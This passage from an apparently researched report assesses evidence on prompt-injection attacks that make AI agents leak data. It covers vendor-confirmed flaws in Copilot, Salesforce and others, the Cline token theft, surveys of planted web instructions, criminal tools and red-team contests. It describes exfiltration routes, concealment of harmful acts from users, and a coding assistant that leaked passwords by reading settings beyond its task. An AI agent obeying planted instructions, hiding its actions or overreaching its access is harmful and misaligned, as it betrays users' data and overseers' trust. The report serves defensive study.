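Cato's researchers also directed AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. This might mean such flaws are getting easier to find. Neither news report gives the hours of work or the number of attempts, so it is hard to compare the effort with the three months EchoLeak took.

Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026 and fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Its confirmation is clearest for the flaw in the code environment, which has a public score. A revision raised that score from 7.4 to 8.6. Antipov doesn't give the reason, but for a flaw that harms only confidentiality and spreads beyond its own component, the CVSS formula produces exactly this change if a scorer first says that a user must do something and then that no user has to. The dispute may have been about what "zero-click"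 means. The CVE numbers for the other two flaws were still marked "reserved" in early December, with no public record.

### The same faults in different products

The ten reports cover email, sales records, programming, web browsing and general office work. HackingPassion, a security blog, also describes an attack on ChatGPT called ZombieAgent, which the security company Radware found in September 2025 and OpenAI patched in December. According to Willison, Johann Rehberger published one report a day in August 2025 on a range of AI tools, all of them vulnerable to prompt injection. He had presumably been collecting the findings for some time, but if one person could publish a month of daily reports, the weakness can't have been confined to a few badly made products.

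In EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, Superhuman, Claude Cowork and Antigravity, the vendor had already limited where data could go, but the data left through a destination on the vendor's approved list. An approved list can stop such leaks only if no outsider can receive data through any address on it. That is hard to ensure when the list includes large services that anyone can use, or addresses that the company no longer maintains.

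Salesforce is the clearest case of a fault returning after a repair. ForcedLeak and SalesBleed both started from the same feature, a public web form that feeds enquiries into a company's customer records. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce corrected its list of approved sites and added a control called Trusted URLs to stop its agents from producing links to unknown sites. A year later, SalesBleed got past Trusted URLs. The first repair had blocked one way of sending data out, but the agent still read strangers' text and could treat it as instructions.

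Copilot has a similar history. Between EchoLeak and ReLeak, Varonis reported Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, the last of which let a web page plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. Copilot also gained new abilities in that time, and Faisal notes that each one gave attackers another way to get data out. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so readers may want to discount this a little. But one team still found three new ways to extract data in a single summer, even though Microsoft runs a large security operation and had worked on the problem for more than a year.

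These patterns support part of Willison's claim from 2025. Products that met his three conditions kept turning out to be vulnerable, more because of how they were built than because of isolated mistakes. The flaws were not necessarily easy to find and use. EchoLeak, which targeted one product, took specialists three months and required a way past several protections.

### "Known issue" and other replies

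Vendors responded differently to these reports. Superhuman treated the one about its email app as an urgent incident, and Willison gave it credit for that. Anthropic fixed the flaw that Ayush Paul reported in Claude's web fetch tool but didn't pay him a reward, saying its own staff had already found the problem. Outsiders can't check that claim, but if it's true, vendors know of more flaws than have been made public.

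Google's page for people who report flaws in Antigravity listed data theft through Antigravity's browser agent among the "known issues". Google was working on them and would not pay for further reports. Another researcher, who had found that data could leave Antigravity through images, said Google had classed this as intended behaviour.

The maker of the coding tool Cursor gave a similar answer in August 2025. Zenity Labs had shown that a message to a company's customer support could end up in a programmer's task list, where Cursor would read it and, at least sometimes, send out a secret key from the programmer's files. Cursor's maker replied, "This is a known issue," and advised users to check every tool they connect and use only those that handle trusted content. Willison thought this advice hard to follow because a stranger's text can get into a company's systems in so many ways.

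A vendor's reply that an attack is a "known issue" is stronger evidence than a silent repair, and it is enough for level 3. It is worse for users, because the product stays the same and they have to protect themselves. It may also reduce what the public learns later. A researcher who expects neither a reward nor a fix has less reason to examine the product again, so a vendor that declares a whole class of attacks known could receive fewer reports than one that pays for reports.

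### Who publishes, and what stays unpublished

Most of the groups that found these flaws sell security, including Cato, Varonis, Zenity, Radware and Noma Security, which found ForcedLeak. Ravia ends the EchoLeak report by offering Aim's own product as protection. The team that tested Fellou works for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Such companies gain from alarming reports, though they would also lose a great deal by inventing one. A vendor's confirmation largely settles whether a flaw existed, but not whether the finder described it accurately. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak could disclose information, but never agreed that it was a "complete compromise".

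A more serious difficulty is that researchers seldom publish their failures, so ten published successes could be the result of ten attempts or of 500. A security company that spends three months trying to take data out of an assistant and fails has little to announce, and its staff will probably move on to another product.

This objection is weaker where the same people succeed repeatedly against the same product. Cato's team broke Copilot in 2025 and in three more ways in 2026, and Varonis reported three Copilot flaws within a year. Other teams' failures can't account for one team's repeated success, and neither company had time for hundreds of long projects in between. So a skilled team with a few months to spare seems to have had a good chance of getting data out of Copilot up to the summer of 2026. We can infer much less from the reports about what an ordinary criminal could do, or about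 products that nobody has written about. A product may be missing from the list because it withstood every attack, because nobody tried, or because its maker classes the problem as already known.

Success rates are also missing. Ravia gives none for EchoLeak, and neither Willison nor the news articles give one for any attack in the table. Willison comes closest, saying that the attack on Cursor worked at least some of the time. A vendor needs only one success to fix a flaw, but a demonstration video would look the same whether the attack works on nine emails out of ten or on one in a thousand. A good report records the number of attempts, which would take the finders very little effort.

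Attacks have often stopped working by the time the public hears of them. Microsoft had finished repairing EchoLeak before Aim published. Salesforce fixed SalesBleed on 18 August 2026, five weeks before Zenity's report, and the last ReLeak flaw was closed 18 days before Cato published. This protects users, because criminals can't just copy the published method. But it also makes the lack of known victims weaker evidence of how hard the attacks were to use, since criminals who wait for researchers to publish never had a working one.

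However, the flaws were open for much longer than the final weeks. Microsoft took about five months to fix Reprompt and, according to the United Nations University (UNU), eight to fix CoSnitch. The last repair for ReLeak came 109 days after the first report. Each flaw had also existed for an unknown time before the researchers found it, and anyone else who found it in that period had no reason to tell the vendor.

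## Has it happened to anyone outside a researcher's test?

It very probably has, at least once. In early 2026 someone stole a credential from Cline, a company that makes an AI coding agent, most likely by planting instructions for another agent that the company used. Cline says that none of its users lost data. There seems to be no well-documented case of a criminal using this kind of attack to take a stranger's mail or files. But people have planted instructions for AI systems on thousands of web pages, and some criminals now advertise tools for doing so.

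### The theft at Cline

Cline keeps its code on GitHub, a site for sharing and discussing software, where anyone with an account can report a problem. On 21 December 2025 the company set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read these reports and give a first response. The agent could run commands on the computer it worked on. That computer held few secrets, but an attacker who controlled it could use it to reach a separate automated process that held the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

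The dates come from three accounts. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives the company's side. In *Clinejection* (2026), Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, describes his attempts to report it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attacker's actions from a public archive of GitHub activity.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 Dec 2025 | Cline starts using the agent | Cline |
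| 1 Jan 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately; three more messages by 7 February bring him only a ticket number | Khan |
| 28 Jan | An unknown account tries the attack on Cline's live project | Bargury |
| 31 Jan to 3 Feb | Cline's nightly release process fails in a way that suggests tampering | Khan |
| 9 Feb | Khan publishes his findings; within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and begins replacing its credentials, but it deletes the wrong token | Cline |
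| 10 Feb | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that he has working credentials for Cline, and Khan warns the company | Khan |
| 11 Feb | Cline assures Khan that the old credentials no longer work | Khan |
| 17 Feb | Someone uses the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline, which stays up for about eight hours | Cline |

A token is a secret string of characters that works like a password. This one let its holder publish the command-line version of Cline on npm, a public registry from which programmers install software. The altered version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline compared the files and found no other change to the program.

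According to excerpts in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the command-line version had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours at an even pace. The security company StepSecurity detected the altered version 14 minutes after it appeared.

Cline described the impact on users as low, but Bargury objected that a breach like this is "as high as it gets". Cline was describing the harm done, while Bargury's objection makes more sense if he meant the harm the thief could have done, since the same token would have worked just as well for publishing malware.

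### How the thief got the token

Someone misused a publishing token, as Cline confirms in its post-mortem and in its security advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces. The evidence strongly suggests that the thief got the token through prompt injection, but this is still an inference.

Cline's post-mortem explains the weakness in the agent and then the misuse of the token, and calls the incident an example of the risks of agents with broad access. It never states outright that the thief got in through the agent. Khan wrote on 9 February that this was "unclear", though it was "the most obvious path". The AI Incident Database says the unknown actor "reportedly" exploited prompt injection. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Clinejection*, writes without qualification that Cline failed to handle the bug report promptly "and were exploited!"

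The attempt of 28 January is the best support for the inference. Bargury found that the attacker copied a method Khan had been testing since 2 January on a publicly visible copy of Cline's project. The attacker withdrew the message after about five minutes and retitled it to look like a user's mistake. The suspicious failures in the release process began three days later. The attempt also had a good chance of working. In Khan's tests on the copy, the agent followed his instructions every time, although he doesn't say how many times he tried.

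If the inference is wrong, someone stole the token another way, perhaps from an employee's laptop, in the same weeks that a stranger was attacking the agent that could lead to it. This is possible but would be quite a coincidence. The evidence doesn't include a log showing that the agent ran the attacker's commands, or that the token left Cline as a result. Bargury couldn't recover the files the attacker had deleted, and he shows no direct link between the account of 28 January and the upload 20 days later.

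He thinks the attacker was a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in the hope of a reward. The same account had probed another company's test project a day earlier, and that company had invited people to look for flaws. The change to Cline was harmless, which also fits a bug hunter. The attacker could also have sent malware to users of Cline's editor extension if they had the credentials by early February, because Cline didn't replace those credentials until 9 February. Even so, this doesn't count as a researcher's test here, because Cline had not agreed to it.

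The case belongs at level 4 of the evidence scale. The archived attempt shows that someone used the attack on an organisation without its consent, and the company certainly lost a secret. Level 5 would require a record showing that the attack on the agent caused that loss. Even then, the loss would be one company credential, not a user's private files. The thief also needed a second stage after attacking the agent, whereas an assistant like Anna's simply sends a file to a stranger.

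Cline concluded that "No user data was accessed or exfiltrated." The company compared every release from the exposed period, in all its distribution channels, with its source code or release records. That is good evidence that the thief never shipped a version of Cline that steals data. It is weaker evidence about what the thief read, but the agent worked on a public software project, where there would have been little user data to find.

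Khan needed expert knowledge to find the weakness, though he notes that each technique was already public. The attacker apparently only had to copy him. Cline made the attack easier still by leaving the agent running for 39 days after Khan's first report. If Cline had answered its security mail, it would probably have removed the agent before 28 January.

### What people plant on web pages

The attacker in the Cline case wrote to one company. An attacker can also put instructions on a public web page and wait for agents to read it. Researchers can search for such pages.

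In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had the company's Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They needed all three steps because most matches came from articles and teaching material about prompt injection. Much of the rest was pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away.

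Google found a "small number" of pages that tried to steal data, but the example it describes was a website owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used these methods in attacks at scale.

The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. These cases include both attempts to steal data and attempts to delete people's files, and the increase may have come mostly from the deletion attempts. At the same pace the number would triple in a year, but three months is a short time from which to project a trend.

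In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, some 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 telltale phrases. They added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected computers. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as real instructions to AI systems, inspecting some individually and labelling others in groups of similar matches. In the Common Crawl sample, about eight pages in every million contained such an instruction.

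They also sorted the instructions by purpose. The shares add up to more than 100% because one instruction can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Confirmed cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20.1% |
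| Override the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Obtain data | 13 | 0.08% |

Thirteen of the planted instructions, about one in 1,200, sought data. Nine asked for the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which is not a user's private data. The other four asked for secrets. Khodayari and colleagues describe these as direct requests to reveal something, and when a model reveals a secret in its answer, the secret has at that point reached only the user.

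Most of the people who planted text were probably not trying to steal data. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions on their own pages, and the authors see a conflict between people who publish on the web and companies that collect their work automatically. Few of these people wrote their own text, since 54 templates account for 95% of the cases.

These searches could show only that the planted text was in place, which is one of the seven links between an attacker's message and a stolen file. Perhaps no agent with access to private data ever opened any of the 13. Even a very large number of planted pages wouldn't amount to level 4 without evidence that somebody's agent had read one.

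### How models react to the planted text

Khodayari and colleagues also tested what models do when they read such pages. In 5,200 trials, they asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different planted instruction. Every model got each page in four forms: plain text, the page's code, the server's full response, and a structured snapshot of the page in a browser.

With plain text, the models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials, and the small models did so in 8%. The rate was 1.1% with the page's code or a snapshot, and 0.2% with the full response. The authors attribute the difference to the page's structure, which reveals that most planted text is invisible to human readers. Converting a page to plain text removes this clue, so the planted words look like any other sentence on the page.

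Part of the difference comes from some models failing on the longer inputs. Errors occurred in 20.3% of trials with the page's code and 25.8% with the full response. But leaving out the failed trials raises the rate for page code only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. With snapshots, models produced errors in only 3.5% of trials and still obeyed in only 1.1%, so keeping the structure probably does help.

These figures don't measure how often data is stolen. The models had no private data to steal and no tools to send it with, and almost none of the text on the web asks for data. A model could count as obeying just by answering in German. The authors caution that a changed summary doesn't show what an agent with tools would do.

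The test doesn't measure how hard such attacks are for a capable attacker either, because it used crude text already on the web. An attacker who had studied one product would write something better. Noticing an attack also didn't always protect a model, since in six trials the model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

Both searches also missed the places where a serious thief would be most likely to leave instructions. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and most social media. It would also miss text that a site shows only to AI agents, and Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound partly for this reason. Above all, Common Crawl doesn't contain anyone's email. EchoLeak began with an email, and only three of the ten later product attacks in the table above used a web page. Someone who wants one company's files has little reason to publish the attack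 where any researcher can find it. The searches are good evidence that mass data theft through public web pages was rare up to early 2026, but they provide very little evidence about attacks on chosen targets.

Google's researchers searched stored copies of web pages and did not observe any agent being hijacked. Google wrote that attackers were "experimenting", with limited sophistication. Some accounts made these findings sound more alarming. In late April, AI News (2026) wrote that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wrote of "live exploitation" in a note. The pages were live, since real people had put them on the web, but "exploitation" implies an attack on somebody's agent, which a search of stored pages can't establish.

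### Tools for sale

The clearest sign that criminals want to steal data this way comes from Proofpoint, a security company that watches criminal forums. Its *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes tools on sale in closed forums from about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for AI agents. Several of the samples are written to obtain financial data, spreadsheets or passwords.

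An advertisement doesn't show that anyone has bought the tool or stolen anything with it, and people who sell to criminals have good reason to exaggerate. Proofpoint calls the methods "still experimental" and doubts whether an agent would process one of the sample files as its maker intended. The tools are a reason to expect cases at level 4 of the evidence scale, but they aren't an example of one. If the tools work, their price matters to the dispute about how easy these attacks are, because anyone with $150 could carry out an attack that once took a specialist months.

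In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported on the same tools. Readers could take the title to mean that the attacks were already under way, but Proofpoint had described people developing and advertising them. Both articles rest on the same research, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Proofpoint writes that the "vast majority" of published material about prompt injection comes from research and speculation rather than attacks observed in the wild. It guesses that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. This weakens the argument that such theft must be hard because so few criminals have tried it, but it doesn't show that the theft is easy.

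Criminals have already aimed planted text at agents for purposes other than data theft. Proofpoint cites a scam page on which Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found text meant to make AI systems that review advertisements approve the scam. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. These cases suggest that some criminals take agents seriously as targets. A criminal who can get an agent to pay him directly may not want the extra work of stealing data and finding a buyer for it.

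*First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a September case from Spain in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and got access to personal data. The case may be important for understanding what hackers can do with AI, but the agent was the attacker's own tool, so the case isn't evidence about whether a stranger can turn someone's assistant against them. A tally based on headlines would mix up these two kinds of event, because "AI agent data breach" fits both.

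### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also leak data when nobody has attacked it. In November 2026, *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a coding assistant couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it went through the settings stored on the computer and leaked live passwords. The same article describes an assistant repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions.

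This agent met only part of Willison's test. It had access to private data and some way of exposing it, but it read nothing written by a stranger. It read far more than it needed while trying to finish its task. Leaked data also isn't always stolen. A password can end up in a conversation log or a shared report without any outsider seeing it, though the owner should still change it.

Such accidents may well be more common than attacks, because they can happen during ordinary work without an attacker. They matter to a company deciding what its agents are allowed to read. But they are not evidence that an outsider can cause a leak deliberately, so counting them as prompt injection would overstate the danger from outsiders.

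The two problems also need partly different remedies. Giving an agent access to fewer secrets and closing the channels it can use to send data out would limit both. A filter that catches planted instructions would not have helped in the coding assistant's case, which involved no planted instructions.

It can be hard to tell whether a leak was an attack or an accident. Suppose a company finds that its agent has posted a password on a public page. If the agent had read a stranger's message earlier that day, the leak might have been an attack, but the company can tell only if it kept a record of what the agent read. Without that record, investigators may mistake an attack for an accident, or the reverse.

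### Why a theft could go unnoticed

Data theft can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place. If an agent does the copying with its owner's permissions, the access records will look normal too.

Attackers can also hide their traces. In EchoLeak, Copilot left the hostile email out of the sources it listed for its answer. According to Proofpoint, one of the advertised tools produces calendar invitations that tell the agent to delete the instructions after following them.

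At Cline, the attacker withdrew his message within minutes, and his account later disappeared from GitHub. Bargury could still recover the message because an independent archive keeps copies of public activity on GitHub. Private mailboxes have no such archive, so if the same attack had gone to an employee's assistant by email and the message had been deleted, an outsider might have found no trace of it.

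The Cline case also shows that a victim can look for a theft and still miss it. By 11 February the company had Khan's report and a warning that someone claimed to hold its credentials. It had checked its published releases and correctly found nothing wrong, because the thief had not yet published anything, and it told Khan that the old tokens no longer worked. Cline learned that someone else still held one of its tokens only when that person used it six days later. If the thief had never used the token, or had stolen a document only to read it, Cline might never have known.

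Even a victim who sees the damage may not connect it with an agent. Criminals also get passwords from fake login pages, infected computers and old breaches of other companies, and a password leaked by an agent looks no different when someone uses it months later. The victim will probably change the password and blame one of these more familiar causes.

These are good reasons to think some thefts could stay hidden, but they aren't evidence that any took place, because they would all hold equally well if none had.

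The lack of a documented theft of users' files is consistent with a few hundred hidden thefts, a few dozen or none, depending on what share of such thefts become public, which nobody has measured. If the share were 1%, an invented figure, and each theft became public independently of the others, 300 thefts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one public case. If it were 10%, 29 thefts would give about the same chance. The lack of a documented case doesn't fit well with hundreds of thousands of thefts, unless almost none of them ever came to light.

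This is too simple because it assumes that each theft is detected or missed independently of the others. If one criminal robs a thousand mailboxes with the same message, every theft may go undetected, or one alert victim may expose them all. The lack of reported cases is also stronger evidence about some thieves than others. Thieves who want money have to empty accounts, demand ransoms or sell the data, and each of these gives somebody a chance to notice, while a spy can read a rival's plans and do nothing else that would reveal the theft. So it's fairly safe to say that criminals were not making large, visible profits from this kind of theft by late 2026, but much less safe to say that nobody was quietly using it against a few chosen targets.

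## What happened when hundreds of people attacked agents in organised competitions?

Participants found working attacks on every model tested, although the great majority of their attempts failed. The most informative contest was the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, held in late 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

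Contest organisers count failed attacks as well as successful ones, which researchers who attack live products seldom do. But the agents in these contests used mock mail, files and tools, so the results belong at level 1 of the evidence scale.

### How the Arena worked

The security company Gray Swan ran the Arena for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design its 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, health care and home automation. In 15 it worked on a software project, and in eight it operated web pages by looking at the screen and clicking.

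Each scenario started partway through a conversation in which a user had asked for something harmless, such as checking for urgent email. The participant wrote text for one fixed spot in the material the agent was about to read. The agent then had one turn to respond and could call several tools during that turn.

An attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful act and give the user no hint of it in its final reply. In the email scenario, the agent had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to see only the final reply, so an attack that leaves no sign there will probably go unnoticed.

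Two automatic judges decided whether an attack had worked. A program compared the agent's tool calls with the action the attacker wanted, and a language model scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on how well it hid the attack. Only a score above 7 counted. The organisers based this threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Two scenarios used only the language model, and seven used only the program, so an attack in those seven could count even if the agent told the user about it.

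Participants could read the whole conversation so far, see which tools the agent had used and look up the exact action they had to make it take. After every attempt they saw the agent's response and could revise their text before submitting it for judging. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack because the attacker changes it in response to how the target behaves.

Gray Swan hid the models' names and changed their order for each participant, so nobody knew which model they were attacking. Anthropic had proposed the contest and its models performed best, but participants could not have deliberately gone easy on them. Most models also drew a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160.

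### What the success rate measures

Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but this is not the chance that an attack on somebody's agent would end in a breach.

Most of the attempts were drafts. Participants submitted only 67,634 of them for judging, about a quarter, and 12.8% of those succeeded. A thief who can practise on his own copy of a product would also write many drafts and send the victim only the finished one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. So for someone who already has a working attack on one of these models and faces the same situation again, 50% is a better guide to the chance of success than the 3.2% rate across all attempts.

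The rate also depends on how participants spent their time. They could pick any model and scenario, and the 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts. Someone who found an attack that worked could resubmit it with a few words changed, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

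The average also hides large differences between models. The table compares the weakest and strongest models. It covers 37 scenarios because the organisers' results exclude the four used in a trial round.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 19,600 | About 12,000 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent did the harmful act, hidden or not | About 16% | About 2% |
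| Scenarios with at least one success | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |

CAISI reported that every model failed at least once, but Opus failed about 60 times and Gemini nearly 1,700. Opus looks very safe by the share of attempts that succeeded, but much less safe by the share of scenarios, because a persistent group of people eventually succeeded in about a third of them.

For data theft, the third row of the table may matter more than the second. Once a file has gone, the thief has it, even if the agent tells its user a moment later. (The 2% for Opus follows from its 0.5% success rate and from the finding that it hid the harmful act about 24% of the time.)

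In Gray Swan's own summary of the results, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) argues that even a 0.5% success rate is a serious risk, because a deployed agent may read thousands of outside items a day. But that rate applies only to hostile texts, and most of what an agent reads is not hostile. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight web pages in a million. An agent that read 1,000 web pages a day would therefore meet a planted instruction about every four months. If each worked 0.5% of the time, the agent would obey one about every 68 years, while a million such agents would together obey about 40 a day. Dziemian's argument is therefore much stronger for a vendor with many users than for any one of them. It is also stronger for a person whom an attacker has singled out, since the share of hostile pages on the web doesn't indicate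 how many hostile messages that person receives.

### How much of it was data theft

Dziemian and colleagues give success rates by type of agent but not by type of harm, so the paper has no success rate for data theft. Its appendix does not list the scenarios, but Gray Swan has published them separately, so anyone can count those that involve theft. Calculating a success rate for them would also require the record of attempts, which Gray Swan has shared in full only with the UK and US institutes.

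Three of the attacks the paper illustrates were meant to steal data, one by forwarding the user's mail, one by attaching a financial statement to a calendar invitation, and one by uploading a project's files. Many of the others did not involve private data. They tried to make the agent open a garage door, post a bad review, buy a larger pack of coffee or edit a software test so that it would always pass.

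The organisers chose harmful acts close to the agent's current task. Marking an email as read is routine for an agent that is sorting email, but sending a financial statement to a stranger is more conspicuous, so a model may be more likely to refuse. If so, the 3.2% overstates how often attempted theft would have worked. This is only a guess, because some thefts, such as forwarding a message, also look like ordinary office work.

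### What carried over to other models

After the contest, the researchers took 2,679 of the successful attacks, at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two more. Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually beat the weaker ones too. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten a weak model rarely beat the stronger ones, and those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, succeeded 0% of the time against Opus.

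This pattern helps an attacker who doesn't know which model his victim uses, because he can practise on the strongest one available and expect a fair chance against the rest. But with only 44 attacks, each of those percentages could be off by about 15 points. The researchers also changed only the model and kept the conversation, tools and target act the same, while a real attacker usually writes to a mailbox he has never seen.

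Some attacks worked in more than one scenario. One template worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant wrote all 63 attacks of this type. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, by the cloud computing company Lambda, describes something similar in the AgentBeats Security Arena, a contest Lambda ran with UC Berkeley. Many of the contest's 1,433 winning attacks did not depend on the agent's job. Less skilled attackers could copy such templates, at least until developers train their models to resist them.

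More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, meaning attacks tended to succeed slightly less often on more capable models. But with so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time, so the true link could be absent or fairly strong. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

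The pattern was clearer among models from the same developer. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the most capable of Anthropic's three models, 1.0% against the second and 1.3% against the least capable. The researchers conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

Google's models also became better at resisting attacks from one generation to the next. The collected attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the attacks, since 344 were included because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But that model would still have failed against at least 37% of the others, so most of the improvement seems real. The comparison can't show whether the improvement came from Google's safety training or from the new model's greater ability.

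### Are the results an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an "upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability". They had good reason to think that an outside attacker would usually do worse than the competitors, because he would have to guess what the user had asked, which tools the agent had and what they were called. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that some normally run alongside their models, and they turned off extended reasoning in most of the models, which may have made them easier to attack. Kimi K2, the only model tested both ways, resisted somewhat better with reasoning on.

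Several conditions held the participants back, so their success rate isn't an upper bound on what attackers could achieve. They had only one turn, so they couldn't win the agent's trust first or follow up on its answer. The prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack, which gave them little financial incentive to spend long on each one. The specialists who found EchoLeak, by comparison, spent three months on one product. Participants also had to hide the harmful act, which roughly halved the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

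Participants probably also had to work by hand. A 2025 copy of the general rules for Gray Swan's contests bans scripts and other automated tools, which a thief would be free to use. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026) ("OpenAI has created an AI hacker to find vulnerabilities") reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. Those scenarios may be unlike the Arena's, and outsiders don't have this model, but the gap is so wide that human volunteers' results are a poor guide to what the best attacks can do.

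The published rates are also averages over everyone's attempts, including early drafts, so they don't show how often the strongest attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the same Opus model failed 4.7% of the time against a single "very strong" attack in another Gray Swan test, compared with 0.5% in the Arena. The Arena's rates are better read as the average result for well-informed people working for small prizes. Dziemian and colleagues warn against using them to judge how secure a model would be in real use.

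### Two earlier contests

Gray Swan had already run a larger contest, the Agent Red Teaming challenge, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) reported $171,800 in prizes and 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The Arena's success rate was close, at 3.2%, but the similarity means little because the attackers were often in a different position.

Participants in the 2025 challenge tried to cause 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, gives an example in which the attacker is the user, who gets an assistant to show him another patient's medical records over several rounds of conversation. This leaks private data, but through direct prompt injection. The contest also covered indirect attacks, so the total of 62,000 includes both kinds.

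Some accounts also make the results sound worse than they were. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the challenge, gives a rate of one violation in every 25 chats, but its own totals of 60,000 violations in more than two million chats work out to fewer than one in 33. The speaker also mentions a "100% success rate on all the agents", which can only mean that every agent failed at some point, not that every attempt succeeded. The abstract of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports success rates near 100%, but on a test that the researchers built from attacks used in the contest.

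Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest was closer to Anna's situation. From December 2024 to February 2025, participants wrote emails intended to hijack a simulated email assistant. They worked against specific defences (Microsoft, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2025), so the contest tested the protections around the model as well as the model itself. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues turned the attacks into a public dataset in *LLMail-Inject* (2025).

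Microsoft's contest gave teams points for each level they solved, with more for harder levels, so a second success on the same level earned nothing extra. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* instead set aside $86,000, half of the prize money, for the people with the most successes. This gave participants a reason to repeat whatever worked, and probably explains part of the very large total.

The timing of LLMail-Inject also hints at how hard it was. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) set the closing date at 20 January 2025 and allowed an extension if fewer than four teams had solved at least a tenth of the levels. The contest ran into February, so nearly every team had probably failed to solve some levels by the planned end, although the $10,000 prize pool was a small incentive. Developers have since replaced the models used in both contests,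 so neither contest is good evidence about current agents.

### What simulated tools leave out

In the Arena's tool-use scenarios, a second language model or a prepared file supplied the results of the agent's tool calls. When an agent tried to send a file, the judge checked the request, and the file did not have to arrive anywhere. Of the seven links between a planted message and a stolen file, the Arena mainly tested the third, whether the agent follows the planted message. The organisers had already placed the message, made sure the agent would read it, and supplied whatever data and tools the attack needed.

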